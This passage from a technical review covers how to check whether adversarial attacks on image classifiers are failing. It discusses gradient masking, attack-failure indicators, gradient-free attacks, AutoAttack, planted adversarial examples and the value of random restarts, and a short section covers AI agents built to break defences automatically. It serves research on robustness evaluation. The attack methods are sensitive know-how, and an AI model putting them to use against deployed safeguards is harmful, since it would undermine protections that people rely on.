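where η is random noise with the same spread as the weights in that layer. The network learns the noise level α during adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues trained networks with and without the noise on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked them with 10 steps of PGD, restarted five times from random points. They then repeated the attack with the average of 25 gradients at each step, which is the EOT repair for stochastic gradients.

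| Network | Budget (ℓ∞) | No attack | PGD | PGD with averaged gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 2/255 | 82.90% | 65.44% | not needed |
| With noise | 2/255 | 83.16% | 70.26% | 62.70% |
| Without noise | 4/255 | 78.12% | 50.94% | not needed |
| With noise | 4/255 | 82.02% | 60.60% | 44.50% |

Under ordinary PGD, the noise seems to add 5 to 10 percentage points of robust accuracy. Averaging the gradients removes the whole gain and leaves the noisy networks slightly less robust than the plain ones. Popovic and colleagues found the same in all 16 noisy networks they tested, including six vision transformers.

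The noisy networks kept the robustness that came from adversarial training, so they did not collapse. Only the extra robustness credited to the noise was false. Popovic and colleagues also relied on the defence's own paper for the claim that the defence shows none of the five signs. Their experiments confirm the absence of one sign, since PGD did more damage than a single-step attack.

The results suggest that the checklist missed this defence because the noise weakened the one-step attack and PGD by similar amounts. At a budget of 2/255, it raised accuracy by about 5 points under both, so PGD was still the stronger attack. When a defence weakens several attacks this evenly, their order can stay the same, and the comparison between them then looks normal.

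The five signs can therefore show that an attack is missing adversarial examples, but an attack with none of these signs may still miss some. The signs also don't identify the cause, which may be masking, ordinary local maxima or a badly tuned attack. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding an attack with averaged gradients to the checks, but note that even this may not catch every case.

### Six indicators of attack failure

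Pintor and colleagues look for problems in the attack's own run. Each of their six indicators points to a particular failure and a repair.

| Indicator | When it fires | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or the software can't compute it | Use a differentiable stand-in on the backward pass (BPDA) |
| Unstable predictions | The loss differs greatly between almost identical inputs | Average gradients (EOT) |
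| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example on the way but returns a later input that isn't one | Return the best input found |
| Incomplete optimisation | The loss is still improving when the attack ends | Take more or larger steps |
| Transfer failure | The result fools a substitute model but not the defended one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Change the loss |

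Silent success is a programming error that Pintor and colleagues found in the PGD code of four widely used libraries. In the original test of one defence, the attack found adversarial examples for 33% of the images and then moved away from them.

The indicator for unstable predictions measures how much the loss varies around an input x:

V(x) = min( (1/s) · Σ |(L₀ − Lᵢ) / L₀|, 1 )

L₀ is the loss at x, and L₁ to Lₛ are the losses at s random points very close to it. Pintor and colleagues used 100 points within a distance of 0.001. The indicator fires if V is at least 0.1. For example, if the loss is 0.50 at x and differs by 0.10 on average at the nearby points, V is 0.2 and the indicator fires. The exact threshold matters little because V averaged 0.41 and 1.00 for the two defences with noisy losses, and no other model exceeded about 0.03.

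For incomplete optimisation, let L̂⁽ⁱ⁾ be the best loss found up to step i. The attack is written here as lowering the loss, so the best value is the lowest. The indicator measures how much of the total improvement came in the last k of n steps:

D(x) = |L̂⁽ⁿ⁾ − L̂⁽ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁾| / (max L̂ − min L̂)

The check flags an attack if D, the share of the total drop in loss that comes in the last k steps, is at least 0.01, with k = 10. Suppose the loss starts at 2.0 and reaches 0.40 at step 90 and 0.30 at step 100. Then D = 0.10/1.70, or about 0.06, so the attack should continue. If an attack has only 10 steps, D is always 1, because the whole drop comes in the last 10. One defence that combines several networks had been tested with a 10-step attack, and its accuracy fell from 48% to 0% when the attack took 100 steps.

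A low D means that the attack has stopped making progress, but it may have stopped at a poor point. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, asked whether the path of a PGD attack reveals how robust a network is. Durgule compared two small networks, adversarially trained with budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing). Their average loss curves under attack looked alike, although their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8% and 68%. However, the curves were recorded at a budget of 0.1, where the accuracies were 73.0% and 75.3%, so we would expect them to be similar. At the first step, successive gradients pointed in much less similar directions in the network trained with the larger budget, even though it was the more robust one. Changing gradient directions are therefore poor evidence of masking on their own.

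Pintor and colleagues used their indicators to repair the evaluations of seven defences. Robust accuracy had been between 32% and 95% under the original attacks, and the repaired attacks cut it to 9% or less in every case. These results show that the indicators can guide repairs, but they are a weak test of how well the indicators detect unknown problems. Pintor and colleagues mostly chose defences with known faults, and they set the indicators' thresholds on the same models.

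### When an unlimited attack gets stuck

Pintor and colleagues call the failure behind the last indicator "unreachable misclassification". The attack can change the image by any amount, but the search still gets stuck before it reaches an image that the classifier gets wrong.

This can happen even with good gradients. In the earlier made-up case with one adjustable pixel, an attack from 0 climbs to the low peak at −3 and stays there, so raising the budget doesn't help. The indicator therefore also flags ordinary local maxima.

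The suggested repair is to change the loss so that the search avoids the dead end. One defence adds a "rejection" class for suspicious inputs, and some attacks got trapped in it. Pintor and colleagues used more steps and a loss that steers away from this class, and accuracy under attack fell from 75% to 3%. They concede that such repairs are hard to find and harder to automate.

They do not suggest changing the starting point as a repair, although their general attack scheme leaves this choice open and lists a sample of the target class as one option. With no budget, an attack that starts from such a sample has succeeded before its first step, so the indicator depends on the starting point as well as on the classifier and the loss. But this success does not measure robustness within a budget, because the sample normally lies far outside the ε-ball.

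Pintor and colleagues also tried the indicator on six published robust models, using two versions of PGD with different losses. They ran the unlimited attack on 10 images per model, and the indicator fired for all six. The attack failed on 2 to 5 of the 10 images for five models and on all 10 for the sixth, a network by Stutz and colleagues. Pintor and colleagues concluded that all six robustness evaluations were unreliable.

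Ten images are too few to say how common the problem is. Two failures out of 10 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 56%, and four out of 10 with a rate from 12% to 74%. But a single failure is enough to show that the search can get stuck.

The bigger problem is that findings about unlimited attacks may not apply to limited ones. An unlimited attack can move far from the original image and get stuck in a region that an attack with a budget of 8/255 would never reach. The indicator also did not trigger on a different adversarially trained network, which Pintor and colleagues attacked with ordinary PGD, so the failures may depend partly on the version of the attack.

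Stutz and colleagues' network kept 90% accuracy at 8/255, far above the 73.71% of the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench at the same budget, so the attack on it probably failed. The other five models scored between 47% and 65%, which is ordinary for RobustBench, and for each of them the two attacks agreed to within 5 points. One of the five is by Rebuffi and colleagues. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) lists their method among the variants of adversarial training that had withstood later attacks. For these five models, the indicator is a reason to try other attacks, but not evidence that their robustness is mostly false.

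### Attacks that do not use gradients

An attack that never computes a gradient provides a more direct check for masking. The method of Uesato and colleagues, which estimates the gradient by shifting the image in random directions, is called simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation, or SPSA:

g = average over i of [ (f(x + δvᵢ) − f(x − δvᵢ)) / 2δ ] · vᵢ

Here f is the loss, δ is a small distance and each vᵢ is a random list of +1s and −1s, one for each colour value. Each list gives a rough estimate of the whole gradient from only two evaluations of the model. The attack averages these estimates and uses the result where PGD would use the true gradient.

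SPSA compares the loss at points a finite distance apart, so it can work where the true gradient is useless. In the earlier example of a defence that rounds a pixel to the nearest multiple of 4, the gradient at 0 is zero. But shifting the pixel by 3 in each direction gives rounded values of 4 and −4, so the attack can compare the losses at those two values.

Uesato and colleagues tested several defences with this approach. On CIFAR-10, accuracy with PixelDefend fell from 75% to below 10%. On ImageNet, accuracy fell from 75% to 0% for a network that removes noise from images before classifying them, and from 36% to below 1% for random resizing and padding. The accuracy of the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues did not drop substantially from the earlier figure of 47%. This supports the view that its robustness does not come from masking, although SPSA could also have missed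 adversarial examples.

Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, used SPSA to check kernel machines and random-feature classifiers for masking. A kernel machine scores an input by its similarity to each training example. A random-feature classifier approximates this with less computation by passing the input through many random functions. They found clear masking only in random-feature classifiers based on the Laplacian kernel, a particular measure of similarity. SPSA lowered the accuracy of these classifiers substantially more than white-box attacks did.

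Yadav and colleagues trace the problem to the random functions. The Laplacian version draws their frequencies from a distribution that often produces very large values, so the output can change rapidly over tiny distances. The gradient follows these small fluctuations, while SPSA's larger shifts are less sensitive to them. The Gaussian kernel version also draws some high frequencies, but PGD can recover over several steps and did more damage than SPSA.

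It is less certain that masking is absent elsewhere. Yadav and colleagues report that one ordinary kernel machine kept 73.4% accuracy on handwritten Japanese characters at a budget of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained neural network. All their white-box attacks used cross-entropy, the loss that saturates in defensive distillation, and SPSA was their only gradient-free check. They acknowledge that attacks developed for neural networks may make kernel machines look more robust than they are, but consider this unlikely because kernel machines should have smooth losses.

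Square Attack, another common check, makes random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to an error, so it doesn't need to compute or estimate a gradient. As with SPSA, if it beats a gradient-based attack, that is strong evidence of gradient obfuscation. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence against obfuscation, because searching without gradients is harder and takes many more evaluations of the model.

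### AutoAttack and RobustBench

AutoAttack combines Square Attack with three gradient-based attacks. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one using cross-entropy and the other using Croce and Hein's rescaled margin. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest successful change. According to Talluri, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy in all but one, often by more than 10 percentage points.

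Pintor and colleagues' results show why it helps to use more than one loss. Against a distilled network, the cross-entropy version of the attack left accuracy at 99%, while the rescaled-margin version cut it to 0%. Against a defence that tries to detect adversarial examples, the cross-entropy version was stronger, leaving 3% accuracy compared with 68% for the rescaled margin. But several attacks can share a weakness. Neither version averages gradients, and both left 12% accuracy on a defence that randomly transforms images. Accuracy fell to 0% once Pintor and colleagues used averaging.

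RobustBench tests submitted models with AutoAttack and flags a result as potentially flawed if Square Attack finds lower robust accuracy than the three gradient-based attacks. This automates the check for one of the five warning signs. AutoAttack also warns about random outputs and zero gradients. Pintor and colleagues point out that the flag can miss flawed evaluations because Square Attack may fail too.

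Later attacks have found adversarial examples that AutoAttack misses. Talluri cites Margin Decomposition, an attack by Ma, Jiang and colleagues that did better on 16 of 20 defended models. Ma and colleagues attribute the difference to imbalanced gradients, where one part of the loss dominates and pushes the search in a poor direction. Talluri also cites Li and colleagues, who found that TRADES, a popular variant of adversarial training, can mask gradients with some choices of batch size, learning rate and the weight given to adversarial examples. The same training method can therefore produce usable gradients in one network and masked gradients in another.

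### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann and colleagues test the attack on a classifier they know is vulnerable. They modify the defended network so that each test image has an adversarial example in its ε-ball, then run the same attack. If it can't find these examples, its failure on the unmodified network is poor evidence of robustness.

For each image, they draw some random points well inside the ε-ball and others exactly at distance ε. They replace only the network's last layer, using a new one that separates the inner points from the outer ones. The original image counts as an inner point, so every outer point is an adversarial example. They skip the image if the new layer can't separate the two groups perfectly. They also scale the new layer's outputs to the range of the original logits, so that an attack that fails because of very large logits will fail here too.

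The test score is the share of images on which the attack finds an adversarial example, and an attack needs at least 0.95 to pass. Zimmermann and colleagues compare this score with that of random sampling, using roughly as many points as the attack has steps. If random sampling does almost as well, the test is too easy. Adding inner points makes the test harder, and adding outer points makes it easier.

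Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, all of which turned out much weaker than reported. The test flagged 11 of them. Other researchers had already broken nine of these, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two.

One of the two was a defence by Sarkar and colleagues, whose original attack scored only 0.04. Zimmermann and colleagues found that part of the network was still changing during the attack. They fixed this error and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored perfectly, and the defence's accuracy fell from a reported 60.15% to 1% or less.

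The other, by Yang and colleagues, includes a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. An attack on such a defence must pass two tests. In the first it has to find a planted example that the detector accepts, and in the second one that the detector rejects. An attack that ignores the detector is unlikely to pass both. The original attack scored 0.26 and 0.63 on these tests. A new attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and cut accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

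The two evaluations that the test missed show its limits. In one, the attack was sound but was given the classifier's predicted labels instead of the true ones. It tried to move each image away from its predicted label, so it corrected the error on some misclassified images. This mistake had no effect in the test because the modified classifier labels every original image correctly, so the predicted and true labels matched. In the other evaluation, the test was too easy because random sampling alone succeeded on more than 75% of images.

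An attack can fail the test and still be useful. Four of the improved attacks scored below 0.95, although they had greatly reduced the accuracy of the defences they targeted. Stronger attacks may exist for those defences. An attack that passes may still be too weak, because the real network's adversarial examples may be harder to find than the planted ones. The standard test also requires the last layer to be a weighted sum, so a nearest-neighbour classifier would need a modified version.

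### AI agents that evaluate defences

Many of these checks end with a person reading the defence's code and designing a new attack. AI agents can do some of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language-model agents could break image defences on their own. Each agent receives a defence's paper and code and has to produce adversarial images.

The agents together broke 87% of defences rewritten as teaching exercises, but only 37% of those in researchers' original code. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences in original code, compared with 13% for the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These figures date from mid-2025 and probably understate what current agents can do.

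In the benchmark's preprint, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) describe 51 implementations of real defences and 24 exercises. Some of the defences had published attacks, which a language model might have seen in training. But giving the agents the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve their results, so prior knowledge probably wasn't a large advantage at the time. According to the preprint, gradient-free search is enough to break some of the defences, so a success doesn't always show that the agent understood why the gradients failed.

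*Claudini* (2026) describes an agent that developed stronger attacks on language models, and suggests testing each new defence with such agents instead of a fixed set of attacks.

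## Which failures a new starting point can cure

When a check shows that an attack is missing adversarial examples, the starting point is the easiest thing to change, because the classifier, the loss and the update rule can stay the same. But a new starting point helps only if the attack missed those examples because of where it started.

### Basins of attraction

When gradient descent takes small steps, the starting point determines which local minimum it finds. In *Iterated Local Search*, Lourenço, Martin and Stützle define a minimum's basin of attraction as the set of starting points from which the search ends at that minimum. An attack succeeds if it starts in the basin of a minimum where the classifier errs.

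*BOSH* (2019) describes a case with two local minima, where the starting region determined which one the attack reached. The minimum an attack reaches from a given start also depends on the search method, since a larger step can jump over a ridge that stops a smaller one. Experiments in *BOSH*, including one with about 400 random starts on a handwritten digit, suggest that attacks that see only the output label are much more sensitive to the starting point than Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack.

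Runs of a local search can end at different points within the same basin. In *Large-scale Testing Global Optimization Methods with Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zarzecki and Arabas (2026) ran a local search many times on the same images and took the different resulting perturbations as evidence of many local optima. However, every run began at the unaltered image, and the runs differed only in the random order in which they changed pixels. Each run then reduced the change to each altered pixel once, in turn. Such a search would end in different places even with a straight class boundary, which has a single closest point.

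### An example in one dimension

Suppose an attacker can change an image only along one line, by an amount u, with a budget of 1. The margin follows straight lines between these made-up points:

| Change u | −1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −1.9 |

The classifier makes mistakes where the margin is negative, between about 0.76 and 0.9 and beyond 1.1. Only the first range lies within the budget.

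At the original image, u = 0, the margin is 0.35 and rises to the right. Small-step descent therefore moves left and stops at a local minimum at u = −0.3, where the margin is 0.2 and the classifier is still correct. Gradient masking does not cause this failure.

Within the budget, descent from any start between −1 and 0.5 ends at −0.3, and descent from any start between 0.5 and 1 ends at 0.8, where the classifier is wrong. A start drawn uniformly from the budget therefore succeeds with probability 0.5/2 = 0.25. Without any descent, a random point would be misclassified only about 7% of the time. The noise also has to be large enough, because the attack would always end at −0.3 if the noise moved the start by at most 0.2.

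An other-class start is a real sample that the model assigns to a class other than the true one. Suppose there is one at u = 3. Binary search moves it towards the original by repeatedly testing the midpoint between a point with the correct label and a point with a wrong one:

- 1.5 gives a wrong label, so the search continues between 0 and 1.5.
- 0.75 gives the correct label, so it continues between 0.75 and 1.5.
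- 1.125 gives a wrong label, so it continues between 0.75 and 1.125.
- 0.9375 gives the correct label, so it continues between 0.9375 and 1.125.

The search closes in on an error at 1.1, which is outside the budget and about 45% further away than the nearest one. The test at 0.75 missed the nearer errors by less than 0.01. A sample at 1.6 would have worked better, because the first midpoint would have been 0.8 and the search would have closed in on 0.76. This is a reason to try several other-class samples.

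A fixed-budget attack could instead project the sample from 3 to the edge of the budget at 1. Descent from just inside the edge leads to 0.8 and succeeds. But the slope changes sign at exactly 1, so an attack that used the slope on the outer side would keep stepping outward and being projected back to 1.

### How many restarts are enough

Let p be the probability that one random start succeeds. It fails with probability 1 − p, and r independent starts all fail with probability (1 − p)ʳ. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore

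1 − (1 − p)ʳ

In the example, at least one of ten restarts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94%. The average number of starts needed is 1/p, or four here. *The Double Entropy Fit Index (DEFI)* (2026) derives the same results for restarts of a different search method.

| Chance per start (p) | 10 restarts | 100 restarts | 10,000 restarts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
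| 1% | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 63% |

If each random restart has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, ten thousand restarts will all fail more than a third of the time, and a 95% chance of at least one success takes about 30,000. Carlini and colleagues note that earlier work found at least ten random starting points effective. But even if each restart has a 10% chance of success, ten restarts will all fail 35% of the time, so ten failures are weak evidence that no better basin exists.

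The formula applies to one image at a time. Suppose p is 50% for half of the images and zero for the rest. The average p is 25%, as in the example, and the formula would give 94% for ten restarts. But ten restarts actually succeed on about 50% of the images, and more restarts barely change this. When robust accuracy stops falling as restarts increase, the remaining images may be robust, or their values of p may be too small for the attack to succeed in that many restarts.

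György and Kocsis (2014), in *Efficient Multi-Start Strategies for Local Search Algorithms*, note that the best value found from uniformly random starts approaches the true maximum of a continuous function with probability 1 as the number of starts grows. This holds even if the local search is useless, because some starting points eventually land close to the maximum. With thousands of dimensions, that can take far too long. A box-shaped region that covers 99% of the allowed range for each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values fills only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the ℓ∞ ball's volume. Real basins need not be box-shaped, so the probability p that a random start lands in one can be much larger than this.

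Restarts can also give similar results when none of them has found the best solution. Lourenço, Martin and Stützle discuss this for problems with a finite set of solutions, such as scheduling. As these problems grow, the results of local searches from random starts cluster more tightly around their average, although much better solutions exist. If the same is true of attacks, the local maxima of similar height that Mądry and colleagues found are only weak evidence against a much higher one.

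*MixTrain* (2018) describes an attack that chooses where to start PGD. It calculates bounds on the network's output over whole regions of inputs and starts in a promising one. This raised the success rate by up to 40% compared with random starts.

Another option is to avoid repeating searches. *Avoiding Redundant Restarts in Multimodal Global Optimization* (de Nobel, Vermetten and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which 8 of 12 restarts ended in local optima that earlier restarts had already found. Likewise, every failed restart in the one-dimensional example ends at the same point, −0.3.

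### Matching the start to the cause

The table compares starting from random noise with starting from an example of another class, for six causes of failure. The comparison is based on an analysis of how the attacks work, not on experiments.

| Cause of failure | Random noise | Other-class start |
|---|---|---|
| Poor local minimum | Helps if a better basin fills enough of the ε-ball | Gives an error, but perhaps not the nearest |
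| Flat region near the input | Helps if the noise reaches past it | Helps if gradients are useful near the class boundary |
| Zero gradients everywhere | Works only by chance | Gives an error, but gradients can't improve it |
| Random gradients | Works mostly by chance | Gives an error, but the gradients stay noisy |
| Wrong gradients | Works only by chance | Gives an error, but gradients can't reliably improve it |
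| Too few steps | Helps if the start is closer to an error | Gives an error, but perhaps a distant one |

An attack that starts from a sample the model assigns to another class always has a misclassified input to return, because the starting point is one. At worst, a minimum-norm attack started this way overestimates the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A fixed-budget attack benefits less, because projecting the sample into the ε-ball may restore the correct label.

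A new start is most useful when an attack is stuck in a poor local minimum, because the gradients are accurate and only the route is bad. Noise succeeds with probability p. An other-class start approaches from the far side of the class boundary, so it avoids the minimum near the original image, but it can stop at another poor point, such as 1.1 in the example. *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) reports that noise did not completely solve the problem of local minima in its attacks, which added other-class starts.

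The attack doesn't move on a flat region. If the margin in the example were flat between −0.2 and 0.2, 80% of uniform random starts would land outside the flat part, but only the 25% above 0.5 would succeed. If the flat region filled the whole budget, random starts within the budget would not help. Starting from an input of another class still could, because binary search needs only labels and ends near the class boundary. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues consider this the region most likely to have reliable gradients, and their attack follows the boundary from there (*Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, 2019).

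This argument is strongest for the saturated softmax of defensive distillation, because the two highest logits are equal at the boundary. In the earlier cat picture, where the logits were multiplied by 100, the computed gradient becomes nonzero once the gap before scaling shrinks from 2 to about 1. Noise helps only if it shrinks the gap that much, while binary search from another class brings the gap close to zero. Changing the loss is simpler, since it removes the saturation at every starting point.

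Measurements in *Busting the Paper Ballot* suggest that such flat regions are more extensive in some networks than in others. The paper tested classifiers that decide whether someone has filled in a bubble on a ballot. For a small convolutional network, the gradient at the first PGD step was exactly zero on all 500 clearly marked bubbles, but on only 28 of 500 borderline marks. For a ResNet-20 trained on the same images, it was zero on all 500 clearly marked bubbles and 496 of the borderline marks. A start near the class boundary might therefore have helped against the small network, but rarely against the ResNet-20.

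Borderline images don't always have better gradients. When the training data also included borderline marks, the ResNet-20 had zero gradients on 304 of the borderline marks and only 23 of the clear ones. The borderline marks were separate images, not points near the clear ones, so these counts are indirect evidence about the effect of a new starting point.

If the gradient is zero everywhere, no starting point gives the attack a direction to follow. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) notes that rounding has this effect in heavily quantised networks, which store their numbers at low precision. In the example, a random start would then succeed only if it was already misclassified, which happens about 7% of the time, or 52% of the time with ten restarts. In thousands of dimensions, the chance could be negligible. Binary search from a point in another class would still reach 1.1, but the attack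 would need a differentiable stand-in or a gradient-free method to improve on that.

Random gradients affect every starting point in the same way. If each step has a 40% chance of going in the wrong direction, the attack makes net progress at one fifth of the normal speed. Averaging several gradients at each step makes wrong steps less likely.

Restarts can also make an attack on a randomised classifier look better than it is. Suppose the classifier mislabels a particular image 10% of the time. If the attacker tests the image once after each of ten restarts and counts any error as a success, the attack appears to succeed about 65% of the time, even if its changes to the image don't make errors more likely. Testing the final image again with new random choices avoids this mistake.

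A gradient that is wrong throughout the input space is no more useful from a new starting point. If a software fault reversed every slope in the example, the attack would climb from 0 to the peak at 0.5. Random starts would succeed only if they were already misclassified, which happens about 7% of the time. The binary search from 3 would be unaffected, but any later step that used the gradient would go the wrong way.

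*Keep It Real* (2025) describes a check for uninformative gradients. The paper tested defences that compress images before classifying them, and all but one failed under 400 steps of PGD with a large budget. Replacing the remaining defence's gradient with random noise gave a similar result, which suggests that the gradient had given the attack little useful information. In such a case, evaluators should repair the gradient before trying more starting points.

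An attack with too few steps moves in the right direction but stops before it reaches an error. Suppose the attack in the example can take only ten steps of 0.01. It must then start above about 0.66 to reach an error, so its chance of success falls from 25% to 17%. More restarts or longer runs make up for this. In *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022), five runs of 100 steps and one run of 500 steps had almost the same success rate. That attack explores widely even without random starts, so the result may not apply to PGD. In the example, extra steps from 0 would not help, because the attack has already settled at −0.3. If the loss has levelled off and the attack has still failed, another start is worth trying, as long as the gradients are sound.

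## Starting from random noise, once or many times

Adding random noise to the original image is the simplest way to get a new starting point, because it needs no other images and no extra gradients. PGD normally starts this way. An evaluator can also repeat the attack from fresh noise and count an image as robust only if every run fails.

### How attackers draw the noise

For an ℓ∞ budget, PGD usually draws a separate random number for each colour value, uniformly between −ε and ε, and adds it to the image:

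x₀ = x + n, where each entry of n is uniform on [−ε, ε]

PGD adds random noise to the input and then clips the result to the valid range. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) notes that PGD adds this noise only once, before the first step, although an attack could add it at every step.

Uniform noise almost never gives a starting point close to the original image. It changes each colour value by ε/2 on average, and over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, its Euclidean length is nearly always about 58% of the maximum the budget allows.

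An attacker can instead draw Gaussian noise, which favours small changes, and clip whatever exceeds the budget ε. The clipped values start at the edge of the ball. They make up about 5% of all values if the standard deviation is ε/2 and about 32% if it is ε.

FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, adjusts the noise to its own results. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, start the first run at the original image. Every later run starts at a random point on a sphere around it, with radius

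min(b, ε) / 2

where b is the size of the smallest successful change so far and ε is a threshold that the evaluator sets. With ε = 0.3 and no success yet, the radius is 0.15. Once the attack has found an adversarial example at distance 0.2, the radius shrinks to 0.1. This keeps the search near the original image, where any better adversarial example must lie.

Researchers give two reasons for starting from noise. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* describes it as a way to avoid ordinary local minima. Uesato and colleagues add noise in case gradient masking has created poor local minima near the data.

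### Final losses over 100,000 restarts

Mądry and colleagues measured how much the starting point matters. For each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, they ran PGD from 100,000 uniformly random points around the image until the loss levelled off. The final losses for each image were tightly clustered, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks. The losses were much lower on the adversarially trained ones.

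The runs reached more than one local maximum of the loss. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the ε-ball, and their changes to the image were nearly orthogonal. The loss dipped between two end points but stayed well above its value at a random point.

Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher peaks than PGD does. Their experiment supports this for peaks with large basins. If 100,000 random starts all miss a higher peak, the chance of reaching it from one start is probably below 3 in 100,000, but it could still be above zero.

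Restarts still lowered robust accuracy a little. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, using 20 starts instead of 1 reduced accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4% with 40 steps per run, and from 91.8% to 89.3% with 100 steps. The attack succeeds on an image if any run causes a misclassification, so small differences in the final loss matter when the image is close to being misclassified.

### Logit pairing on MNIST

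Other training methods can make the starting point far more important. Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed three ways to make a network robust by adding a penalty on its logits during training:

- Adversarial logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of an image and those of its adversarial version.
- Clean logit pairing penalises the difference between the logits of two randomly chosen, unaltered images, which usually belong to different classes.
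- Logit squeezing penalises large logits.

For adversarial logit pairing, the training loss is

J + λ · average of ‖z(x) − z(x′)‖²

where J is the usual loss for adversarial training, z gives the logits, x′ is the adversarial version of x, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Clean logit pairing and logit squeezing are much cheaper because they need no adversarial examples. Kannan and colleagues were surprised that clean logit pairing seemed to give high robustness. Their standard MNIST attack was 40 steps of PGD from one random start.

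In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested whether this robustness was real. Kannan and colleagues had not released their networks for the two methods that need little compute, so Mosbach's team trained their own. They attacked 1,000 MNIST images with a budget of 76.5 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, or 0.3 on a scale of 0 to 1. The small steps in the table are 2.55 and the large ones are 50, both on the 0 to 255 scale.

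| Training method | 40 small steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 1 start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Adversarial logit pairing without adversarial training | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.9% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| Adversarial training with adversarial logit pairing | 96.6% | 93.8% | 85.7% |

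The table separates the effect of restarts from that of better PGD settings. With one start, larger steps and longer runs cut the robust accuracy of logit squeezing from 70.6% to 39.0%. Using 10,000 starts with the same settings cut it further to 5.0%, so better settings and restarts contributed about equally. For clean logit pairing, better settings lowered robust accuracy by 33 percentage points and restarts lowered it by 25.

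With adversarial training, 10,000 starts lowered accuracy by only 4.7 points. We would expect such a small drop if most of the robustness is real, and it fits the tightly clustered losses that Mądry and colleagues found.

Using more restarts also reversed the ranking of two networks. With one start and large steps, adversarial training scored slightly higher with adversarial logit pairing than without it (93.8% against 92.7%), but with 10,000 starts it scored lower (85.7% against 88.0%). Although these differences are small for a test on 1,000 images, they show that a weak attack can make the less robust network look more robust.

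A check with SPSA, the gradient-free attack, would have revealed only part of the problem. On clean logit pairing, SPSA reduced accuracy to 44.8%, while PGD with small steps reduced it only to 62.4%. A gradient-free attack outperforming a gradient-based one is one warning sign of masked gradients. When PGD used more and larger steps, it outperformed SPSA and the warning sign disappeared. But PGD still missed adversarial examples for a quarter of the images and found them only with more starts.

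### Images that need a lucky start

Mosbach and colleagues also plotted histograms of the final losses of all 10,000 runs for individual images, using the network trained with clean logit pairing. They marked a loss of −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, above which the image must be misclassified: the true class has a probability below 10%, so one of the other nine classes must have a higher one. For some images, only runs from a good starting point reached a high loss. These histograms are the most direct evidence that the starting point mattered, because all runs for an image used the same network, step size and number of steps.

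Mosbach and colleagues plotted the loss along two random directions and found many local maxima near the images. In the network with adversarial logit pairing but no adversarial training, the plots show a local maximum at the original image. An attack that starts there may have no uphill direction to follow, so it needs noise to move away from that point.

That network nevertheless kept 88.9% accuracy after 10,000 restarts. Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether adversarial logit pairing adds real robustness or only distorts the loss in a way their strongest attack couldn't overcome.

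### A smaller effect on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, changing the number and size of PGD steps lowered robust accuracy more than adding random starts did. Mosbach and colleagues used a perturbation budget of 16/255, twice the usual one. For logit squeezing, replacing 10 steps of size 2 with 400 steps of size 4 cut robust accuracy from 27.0% to 7.0%, and using 100 starts instead of 1 then cut it to 1.7%. For adversarial training, the same changes cut it from 16.0% to 7.6% and then to 6.7%.

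Restarts lowered accuracy less on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, but that doesn't show that starting points matter less on CIFAR-10. Mosbach and colleagues used 100 starts on CIFAR-10 and 10,000 on MNIST, and CIFAR-10 accuracy was already so low that it had little room to fall. For logit squeezing, restarts fooled the model on about three quarters of the CIFAR-10 images that had survived a single long run, compared with 87% on MNIST.

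The 10-step attack was also too short to make good use of a noisy start. Ten steps of size 2 can move a colour value by at most 20, but the ball is 32 wide. A value has a 37.5% chance of being too far from a given edge to reach it from a uniform random start, whereas it can reach either edge in 8 steps from the original image. Noise can therefore weaken a short attack unless the evaluator also allows more or larger steps.

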